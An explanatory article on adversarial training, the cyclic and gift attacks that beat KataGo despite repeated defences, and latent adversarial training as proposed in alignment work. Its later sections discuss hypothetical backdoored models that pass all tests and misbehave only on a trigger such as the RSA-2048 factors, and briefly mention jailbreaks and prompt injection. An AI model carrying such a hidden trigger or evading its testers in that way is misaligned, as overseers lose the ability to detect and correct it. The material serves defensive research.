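# Latent adversarial training as a defence against exploits that evade standard adversarial training

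## What are adversarial training and policy-level attacks?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An attacker, usually an algorithm, searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs until it handles them correctly. This protects the model against the attack that supplied the training inputs, but much less reliably against other attacks, and a new attacker often finds another exploit.

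Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a variant of adversarial training in which the attacker alters the numbers a neural network computes internally, rather than its input. Its proponents hope that the resulting robustness will extend to undiscovered attacks. Game-playing programs are a hard test of this because an opponent can defeat them by making legal moves that lead to positions they play badly. Programs that play Go far better than any human have lost this way.

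### Adversarial examples

The problem first drew attention in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label to a picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described deep networks that do well on ordinary test images but misclassify other images that look just the same. Such an image is called an adversarial example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it as an altered image that is within a small distance of the original, by some chosen measure, and that the classifier labels wrongly.

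In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a classifier's label for a photograph by shifting each input value by only 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They attribute the effect to the large number of inputs. If one unit of a network takes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, and the weights have average size *m*, an attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by ε*mn*. With 10,000 inputs and an ε of 0.007, the sum changes by 70*m*, although no single input changes noticeably.

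### Standard adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried an early form of adversarial training. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's output is) with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, giving clean and attacked digits equal weight. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90% in two versions of the experiment. The benefit came from training on the worst perturbations, which random noise almost never produces.

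Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the method as a min-max problem, and their statement has become the standard one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while staying within the perturbation budget ε. A norm measures the size of δ, and Mądry and colleagues mainly use the largest change to any single pixel. In the outer part, the developer adjusts θ to make the average loss on the attacked inputs as low as possible. In practice, the attacker perturbs a batch of examples, the developer updates the model on them, and the attacker starts again on the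 updated model.

If the loss stays low for every perturbation within the budget, no attack within the budget can succeed. But this protection covers only the perturbations that the developer chose to allow.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step exceeds the budget, the attacker moves back to the nearest point within it, then repeats the process. When they restarted this procedure 100,000 times on single images, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD.

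They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A network trained with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The same network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the partial robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. They also trained networks against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. For large budgets, those networks learned the peculiarities of that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

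### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations, or latents. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write the network as two functions in sequence. A feature extractor *f* turns the input *x* into activations *f*(*x*), and a head *g* turns those activations into the output *g*(*f*(*x*)). The network can be split into *f* and *g* at any layer. Standard adversarial training adds adversarial perturbations to *x*, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) adds them to *f*(*x*).

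The residual stream is the natural place to make the cut in a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a vector or list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from a running vector at every token position and adds its own result back. This running vector is the residual stream, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the stream as a shared channel to which components add. This additive structure is convenient for an attacker who works inside the model, because a vector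 added at one layer stays in the stream for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it.

### Three kinds of attack

The attacks described so far make a small change to one input. They require an attacker who can edit the input directly and a harmless original to measure the change against.

Jailbreaks and backdoor triggers need not be small changes to an input. A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets a language model to give output it was trained to refuse. Casper and colleagues list persuasive text, little-used languages, coded messages and pictures made of typed characters among the known forms. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain patch in an image. Almost anything can serve as the trigger, so a developer who does not know what it is can test the model at length without finding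 it.

In a policy-level attack, the attacker influences what the victim observes through its own actions, without editing the victim's input directly. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, and an adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent, the victim, play badly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with examples from driving and finance. A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot rewrite arbitrary pixels. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed, but cannot change anyone else's orders.

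Gleave and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in simulated contests between robots. In one, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a second humanoid tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained the blocker by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward for winning. The resulting blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the contests, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so physical obstruction could not explain its earlier losses. The runner had lost because of what it observed, even though every observation came from moves that the simulation allowed.

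Attacks of this kind have no natural ε. In image classification, ε measures the distance from an original picture whose correct label is known, and a small enough change leaves that label correct. A game has no original position against which to measure the opponent's play. The distance between two board positions is also a poor guide to how much they differ in meaning, since one extra stone in Go can decide whether a large group lives or dies. And an adversary may play a hundred legal moves and reach a position unlike any the victim has encountered.

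Attacks based on small input changes can be adapted to Go, but the result is artificial. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) discuss an attack by Lan and colleagues that adds two chosen moves to the board to make a Go program play poorly. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can make an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. They restrict their own adversaries to placing stones and passing, like any other player.

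Other measures must then replace ε. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use three: whether an adversary can induce game-losing blunders that a human would not make, how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether the victim can avoid the exploit by using more computation before each move.

### How a Go program chooses a move

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Most research on policy-level attacks against strong systems concerns KataGo, an open-source Go program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

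The network has a shared trunk and several heads, so it fits the description of a feature extractor *f* followed by *g*. The policy head (often called the policy network) gives each legal move a probability of being good. The value head (or value network) estimates who will win from the current position. KataGo plays against itself to train the policy head to predict the moves that the search favours and the value head to predict the winner.

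During a game, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions that might follow from the present one. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move *c* with the highest score:

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

*V*(*c*) is the average value of the positions already examined beyond that move, *P*(*c*) is the policy head's probability for it, and *N*(*c*) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all available moves. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have rarely been tried. When the search reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages. After a fixed number of passes, the program generally plays the move it has explored most.

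After 100 passes through a position, an untried move has a bonus of 1.1 if the policy head gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.011 if the probability is 0.1%. In the second case, the search may take a long time to try the move.

The visit count is the number of positions the program examines this way before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional when it used no search, ranked among the world's top 500 with 8 visits, and became superhuman beyond 128. At 512 visits, they estimate it was more than 600 points above the best human on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Each doubling of visits adds roughly the same number of points. For a stronger network from the end of 2023, Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits.

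Search corrects many of the network's errors because the consequences of a bad move often become clear a few turns later. But the same network also evaluates those later positions. If it misjudges a whole type of position, the error can recur throughout the search tree, and more visits help less than expected. The cyclic attack relies on this kind of error. The victim misjudges a ring-shaped group of its stones and loses the group.

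### The adaptive attacker

A defence can stop an attack without removing the weakness behind it. PGD, for example, needs useful gradients, so a defence that scrambles them will make PGD fail, but the adversarial examples still exist and other search methods can find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on scrambled gradients. They designed new attacks for each of the seven and broke six completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, did not rely on scrambled gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

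An adaptive attacker designs an attack against a specific defence that is already in place. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls withstanding older attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and considers tests with such attacks to be of very limited use. Even when a defence's designers attempt an adaptive test, that is not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted one, and concluded that the work cannot be automated because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. The same standard now applies to language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's models from malicious instructions planted in the material they read, treats non-adaptive tests only as a baseline, because a real attacker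 who knows the defence will optimise against it.

For a game-playing agent, an adaptive test means training a new adversary against the defended victim. Tseng and colleagues do this for Go, letting the adversary query the defended network but not read its weights. The robot contests had already shown the need for such a test. Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against the adversary that had beaten it, and the victim learned to cope with that adversary. When they repeated the attack on the improved victim, they obtained a new adversary that beat it, this time by physically getting in its way.

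## Why does standard adversarial training leave Go programs open to new exploits?

As with the simulated robots, training a Go program against a known adversary usually stops that adversary from winning, but researchers can then train a new one that beats the program. The Go results are stronger evidence because the attacked programs play far better than any human and KataGo's developer tried more than once to fix the weakness.

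### Retraining a simulated robot

In a game between a runner and a blocker, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary for 20 million time steps that beat a runner trained for at least 680 million against earlier versions of its opponent. When they retrained the runner against only the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. When they retrained it against a random mix of the two, it did about as well against the adversary and lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, compared with a little under half before. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They also beat the original runner, so the weakness they exploited existed before the retraining.

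Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victim's policy network and fitted a statistical model to those from play against a normal opponent. Under that model, the adversary produced the least probable activations, slightly less probable than those produced by an opponent moving at random. The random opponent won less than 1% of these contests, so unusual activations alone do not explain the victim's losses. The adversary had found particular unusual states in which the victim moved badly. Retraining the victim on one set of these states does not necessarily change how it moves in others, which may be why a second adversary could succeed.

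These victims were weaker than humans at the tasks they simulated, however, and a stronger agent might have had no such gaps.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested that possibility on KataGo with a training method they call victim-play. They freeze the victim, have the adversary play many games against it, and train the adversary's network only on its own turns, because they want it to exploit the victim and not to imitate it. The adversary searches before each move, as KataGo does, but whenever the search reaches the victim's turn, it takes the reply from the victim's own policy network. The adversary therefore plans against this particular opponent's likely replies, including its mistakes.

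An adversary that starts from random weights loses every game to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo first, and moved to a stronger version, or one with more search, whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. Under the rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost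 all 1,000 games it played.

Training a new adversary against the patched program produced the cyclic attack. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games even against KataGo without the patch, at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above human level. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. At ten million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games, and a search of that size takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but not enough to make search a practical defence.

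### How the cyclic attack works

A Go player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points directly next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, describes how the cyclic attack works. The adversary forms a small group of stones, and the victim surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then encircles the ring from outside and fills its liberties, while the victim misses repeated chances to save it. When the adversary fills the last liberty, it captures the whole ring and usually wins the game.

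Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs because it has trained only against KataGo, and its strategy depends on the opponent leaving the small group inside the ring alone. A human who sees the danger captures that group, which has few liberties and cannot escape. As in rock, paper, scissors, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. Self-play is a poor way to discover such a strategy because both players use the same network and misjudge the position in the same way.

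The attack does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without help from a computer, he then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would practically never lose.

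### KataGo's own adversarial training

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began a mild form of adversarial training, chosen to leave the program's ordinary play intact. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and KataGo learned from playing both sides. As Go players found other cyclic positions, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

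Standard adversarial training stopped the known attack. Wang and colleagues report that the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits. They then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, using about as much computing as one Nvidia V100 chip does in 1,155 days. The further-trained adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

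Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training. They trained the adversary for a further 1,098 GPU-days, and its cyclic attack then won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. *Positional adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, follows one of the games at 65,536 visits move by move. The victim had loosely surrounded the inside group by move 98. It could still have saved its ring at move 210, but lost it at move 217.

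The new adversary built nearly the same inside group every time, whereas the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training removed many versions of the attack, so an adversary has to be more exact to use those that remain.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started a second adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would explore other strategies. It found a weakness that did not involve rings of stones, and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. Its training used 6% as much computation as that network's.

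The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a place where the victim can add a stone that leaves two stones open to capture, then takes both with a single stone. The victim now needs to take that stone back, but superko forbids it. The adversary uses the delay to complete a second eye, an enclosed empty point, for a group that was effectively dead. An opponent cannot capture a group with two eyes, so the group survives and the score swings in the adversary's favour.

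*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the victim estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206, it repeatedly offered the adversary two stones, which did no harm at first. But one of these gifts revived one of the adversary's groups at move 344, and another revived a second group at move 366, which decided the game.

Missing information is unlikely to explain the mistake, because one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Even without that rule, the victim would gain nothing by giving away the stones. A human can avoid the loss by not offering them.

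More search helps against the gift attack. The adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only against a victim using a single visit. The damage follows within a few moves of the gift, so a slightly longer search in that part of the board will reveal it. By contrast, a ring may be impossible to save many moves before its capture, and an adversary can delay the capture further by giving its own surrounding stones more liberties.

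Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and that of the previous winter's cyclic attack had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network, again starting from an older adversary. After only 293 GPU-days of additional training, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It differed from the earlier cyclic attack mainly in using a larger, longer ring. Pelrine found this version much easier to copy than the previous one. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, whereas he had needed more than 20 attempts to win with the earlier attack at 512 visits.

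Tseng and colleagues summarise that fine-tuning raised the attack's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. They don't give a visit count for the 92%, and the results at high visit counts better indicate how a strong, careful victim would fare.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relied on positions that people had collected, and it updated them only occasionally. A more systematic defence would alternate between training an adversary and training the victim until few attacks remained. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the original KataGo victim and cyclic adversary.

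In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, which was frozen, and the rest against itself to maintain its general strength. Once its win rate levelled off, the researchers froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, and it stayed resistant to earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though an amateur could beat these adversaries' strategy.

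The victim was still exploitable after nine rounds of adversarial training. One more round of training produced an adversary that won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary's total training compute was 26% of the victim's, including the compute for all the adversaries used to train the victim.

That adversary had trained alongside the victim for nine rounds, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another one that had not played against the intermediate victims. It started from the early, non-cyclic version of the original adversary and again learned a cyclic attack, this time with a long, thin ring held together by joints that are normally very safe. It used less than 5% of the victim's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A second independent adversary won 91% and 5%, respectively.

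The gap between 512 and 4,096 visits shows that the defence improved, since the original adversary had beaten the original victim at both, but it is weak evidence of safety. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts, so an adversary that has stalled may still improve. The 42% result shows that a successful attack existed at high visit counts.

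### Replacing the network's architecture

Other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, also lose to cyclic attacks. Like KataGo, they use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which would fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem.

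Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely on games it played against itself. They estimate that it nearly matched the best human players at 32,768 visits and surpassed them at 65,536, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

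The fault also appeared on small boards, where a global view should be easier. The researchers built a cyclic position on an 11×11 board, with Black winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. More training made the transformer stronger overall but also more vulnerable to the original adversary.

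These results count strongly against convolution as the sole cause. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

### What the defences achieved

The table shows Tseng and colleagues' results with adversaries trained after each defence was in place. A dash means they give no exact figure for that combination.

| Defended victim | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
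|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inside shape | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Independent, from an early start | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds of training | Independent, from the original | 91% | 5% | – |
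| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | – | – | 78% |

Stopping an attack that has already appeared takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Adversarial training might eventually work if a defender could collect enough different attacks, but they are in short supply, and each one takes a lot of compute to find.

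The defences also meant that some new attacks needed more computation. Wang and colleagues' adversary needed more for each gain in win rate against the adversarially trained KataGo than against the original. Against the victim trained over nine rounds, an independent adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary did against an undefended KataGo, but its progress then stalled at higher visit counts.

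Nine rounds of adversarial training modestly reduced the victim's ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from, though still clearly superhuman.

None of the defended programs met Tseng and colleagues' standards for robustness. An amateur could almost always avoid the blunders that lost them games. Training the adversaries against KataGo and the nine-round victim took between 5% and 26% as much compute as training their victims. The victims also needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves playing at 512 visits, so extra search helped less than it should have.

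### A missing feature

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". A person who understands one cyclic attack can defend against nearly all of them, because the same defence works whatever the ring looks like. The victims behave as if each version were a separate problem. During the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size, position and stone pattern of the inside group. Each change was enough to beat a victim that had learned to handle the previous version, though none made the positions harder for a human.

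Attacks also carried over from one defended program to another. The final adversary of the nine rounds, trained only against that series of victims, won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. The two programs shared much of the same weakness despite having had different forms of adversarial training.

The evidence for this diagnosis is mainly behavioural, and the evidence from inside the network is less complete. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a cyclic position and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate grids of activations covering the board) differed strongly. Adversarial training changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The network's activations therefore respond to the difference between a ring and a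 broken ring, but the network seems to lack a general and correct way of using that difference to judge whether the group will survive.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same habits, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games and never encounter the positions where that method fails. But the nine-round victim encountered such positions in nearly a fifth of its games and still learned no general rule. Those rounds retrained a network that self-play had already shaped, so we can't tell from them what a network would learn if it faced cyclic attacks from the beginning.

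### KataGo's robustness since 2024

A network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks has given better results than the pure transformer, though on an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternate the two kinds of block. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on the same million human games. On 24 games from the cyclic adversary of Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 23.91% for the mixed network and 70.44% for the convolutional one. The mixed network also evaluated ring-shaped groups more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58.

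This is evidence that architecture affects how well a network handles rings, but it is weak evidence about security because the attack was an old one designed for a different program. Wu's hand-made positions had made the same adversary almost completely ineffective, but it became effective again with further training. To compare the mixed network with the defences in the table, researchers would need to test it against an adversary trained specifically against it.

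The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network for which Tseng and colleagues report such a test, in a paper they last revised in January 2025. KataGo also began to release larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because doing so would have required changes to their software. KataGo has since added support for transformers. Its current networks may resist cyclic attacks better than the older ones did, but there is no good way to tell without training a new adversary, because the earlier networks also looked secure against every attack that their developer had included in training.

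Tseng and colleagues propose two ways forward. The first is for the victim to learn more from each attack, so that training on a few rings would protect it against the rest. The second is to find attacks with much less compute and train on far more of them, for which they suggest latent adversarial training, among other methods.

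## Why was attacking a model's internal state proposed as a remedy?

Latent adversarial training grew out of work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Between 2018 and 2022, several alignment researchers argued for letting an attacker alter a model's internal state. They were worried about a system that behaves well throughout training and then does something catastrophic in a situation that its testers could not have created. Tseng and colleagues later suggested the method for Go, where the failures are different.

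### Failures that no test input can trigger

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, considered cases in which a single action could do irreversible damage. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on his writing, explains the reasoning. Suppose the developer can recognise a catastrophic action slowly but reliably, and that such an action does no harm in training, where the inputs are artificial. Before each use, the developer could run the model in every possible situation and train it on the ones where it failed. This would work in principle, but there are far too many situations to test, even for a chess program. Adversarial training instead searches for the situations where the model fails.

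The search for failures will miss some of them. In 2018, Christiano gave the example of a search that takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds to find the *N*th failure. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a second year would find only one more. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so failures that the developer never found will eventually occur.

A long record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence than it may seem, as Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) shows with a calculation. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with a fixed probability at each step, all values of that probability were equally likely before training, and the model has behaved acceptably in all *n* training steps. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next *m* steps is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million good steps, that is about 1% over the next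 10,000 steps, but 50% over the next million. The calculation also assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in training. If the model can distinguish the two, its training record may be almost no evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Hubinger's main example, which he takes from Christiano, is a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. This number is the product of two large primes and comes from a public factoring challenge. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, but nobody knew them when Hubinger wrote. An attacker might understand the model completely and still be unable to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour. Adversarial training would therefore miss the problem, and the model could do harm years later, once someone published the factors.

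The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The notes on Christiano's work give the example of a blockchain, a shared ledger that takes a lot of computation to extend. A model's behaviour could change only when it is given a blockchain of a length that will exist by 2030 but that nobody could fabricate before then.

Hubinger also considered triggers that might be impossible to produce, such as an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. An attacker can show that a triggering input exists for RSA-2048, because the number certainly has factors, but in 2019 nobody could show that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the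 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released the proof as a library of about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. A model built in 2019 with this trigger would have passed every test for seven years before the triggering text became available.

### Describing a failure instead of producing it

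Christiano proposed making the attacker's task easier. In Hubinger's account, the attacker may supply a pseudo-input, a description that many possible inputs would satisfy, instead of a specific input. For example, anyone can write "The input contains a factorisation of RSA-2048" without being able to factor the number. The developer then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. This approach takes its name, relaxed adversarial training, from Hubinger's title.

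Christiano set two conditions for the approach to work. It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the attacker to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. An attacker free to describe anything could propose "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass, because the description already assumes the failure. Christiano therefore allowed descriptions such as "an input that contains X" but excluded those that assume the failure.

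Hubinger found that exclusion hard to implement and replaced it with probabilities. In his version, the attacker proposes a pseudo-input α, and the model *M* receives the penalty

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\, x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

The first factor is the probability that an input *x* encountered in deployment fits the description. The second is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably, written *C*(*M*, *x*), on an input that fits. Both are estimated by an overseer, which Hubinger calls an amplified version of the model. In the simplest case, the overseer is a person who can consult the model while answering.

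A footnote adapts the penalty to a fixed set of deployment inputs, which suits the RSA-2048 example better. If the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the factors will turn up in deployment, and a 90% chance that the model will then misbehave, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, even though nobody has seen such an input. An absurd description gets a small penalty even if the model would certainly misbehave on it, because the chance of such an input turning up is close to zero.

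The product is the probability that an input fits the description and makes the model misbehave. It can't exceed the model's overall probability of misbehaving, and it equals that probability when the description covers every input on which the model fails. The description "any input at all" always covers them, but it doesn't help the overseer, because the second factor is then the overall probability the overseer wanted to know. Hubinger acknowledges that his version moves much of the difficulty from the attacker to the probability estimates.

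The overseer has to base those estimates on what is happening inside the model, because testing would require inputs that contain the factors, and nobody can sample those. Hubinger concludes that relaxed adversarial training has little chance of working without transparency, meaning methods for understanding a model's internal workings. Developers must find a safe model that is also transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is safe.

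### Jermyn's Surgeon

An attacker that can alter activations may not need such a complete understanding, because it can change the model's internal state and see what happens without knowing which input, if any, would have produced that state. *low vs high stakes alignment* lists this approach among Christiano's own suggestions, but Jermyn (2022) developed it into a training method in *Latent Adversarial Training* and gave it its name in the alignment literature.

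Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and its attacker the Surgeon. The Agent processes an ordinary input. The Surgeon has access to the input, the activations and the output, and looks for a change to the activations that makes the output as bad as possible. Training then adjusts the Agent to do well despite the change. Jermyn compares these changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can put something like the idea of hurting people into the Agent even when the input is harmless, and the Agent learns not to act on it.

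If the model misbehaves only on seeing the factors of RSA-2048, it must contain an internal signal that separates "factors present" from "factors absent". The Surgeon only has to find this signal and set it to "factors present", which doesn't require factoring the number. The model then misbehaves during training, where the developer can correct it.

The notes quote an argument by Christiano for why a model would contain such a switch even if the trigger never appears in training. Harmful behaviour of the kind he feared takes intelligence, and training produces intelligence only in the parts of a network that affect its performance on training inputs. The harmful behaviour must therefore rely on machinery that the model already uses in training, and in some sense the model must be checking for its trigger all along. The notes leave open whether this argument is right. It concerns what training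 tends to produce, and it does not guarantee that the check is a single number that an attacker can easily change.

### How much the Surgeon may change

The Surgeon faces the same tension as Christiano's two conditions. If it can change anything, it always wins and the Agent learns nothing, but if it can change very little, it may never reach the switch. Jermyn illustrates the first problem with a language model that should never write the word "kill". A Surgeon with access to the final layer can always produce the word by pushing the activations there towards it, whatever the rest of the model has computed.

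Jermyn proposes three limits on the Surgeon. It should not touch the last few layers. It should change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, or it could overwrite the model's state completely. And it should make only moderate changes, because an extreme value in even one place can break the output in ways unrelated to safety. He expects developers to find the right settings by experimenting on small models, where a Surgeon with too much freedom is easy to spot because the Agent never improves. They could start with strict limits and relax them as the Agent gets better.

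The Surgeon should also be simple. Jermyn imagines something like a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unexpected values to see whether it breaks, but with access to the model's memory. It could follow the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, or try random changes and keep the ones that do the most damage. He doesn't want it to be a large neural network, which might have harmful aims and could train the Agent to share them.

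A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* used the RSA-2048 example to explain a problem with limiting the size of the changes. Suppose one activation is very large when the factors are present and very small otherwise. If the Surgeon can make only a small change to each activation, it can't make this one large directly. It would have to find small changes to many earlier activations that together make it large, and the only way to do that might be to imitate the effect of the real factors, which would again require the Surgeon to factor the number.

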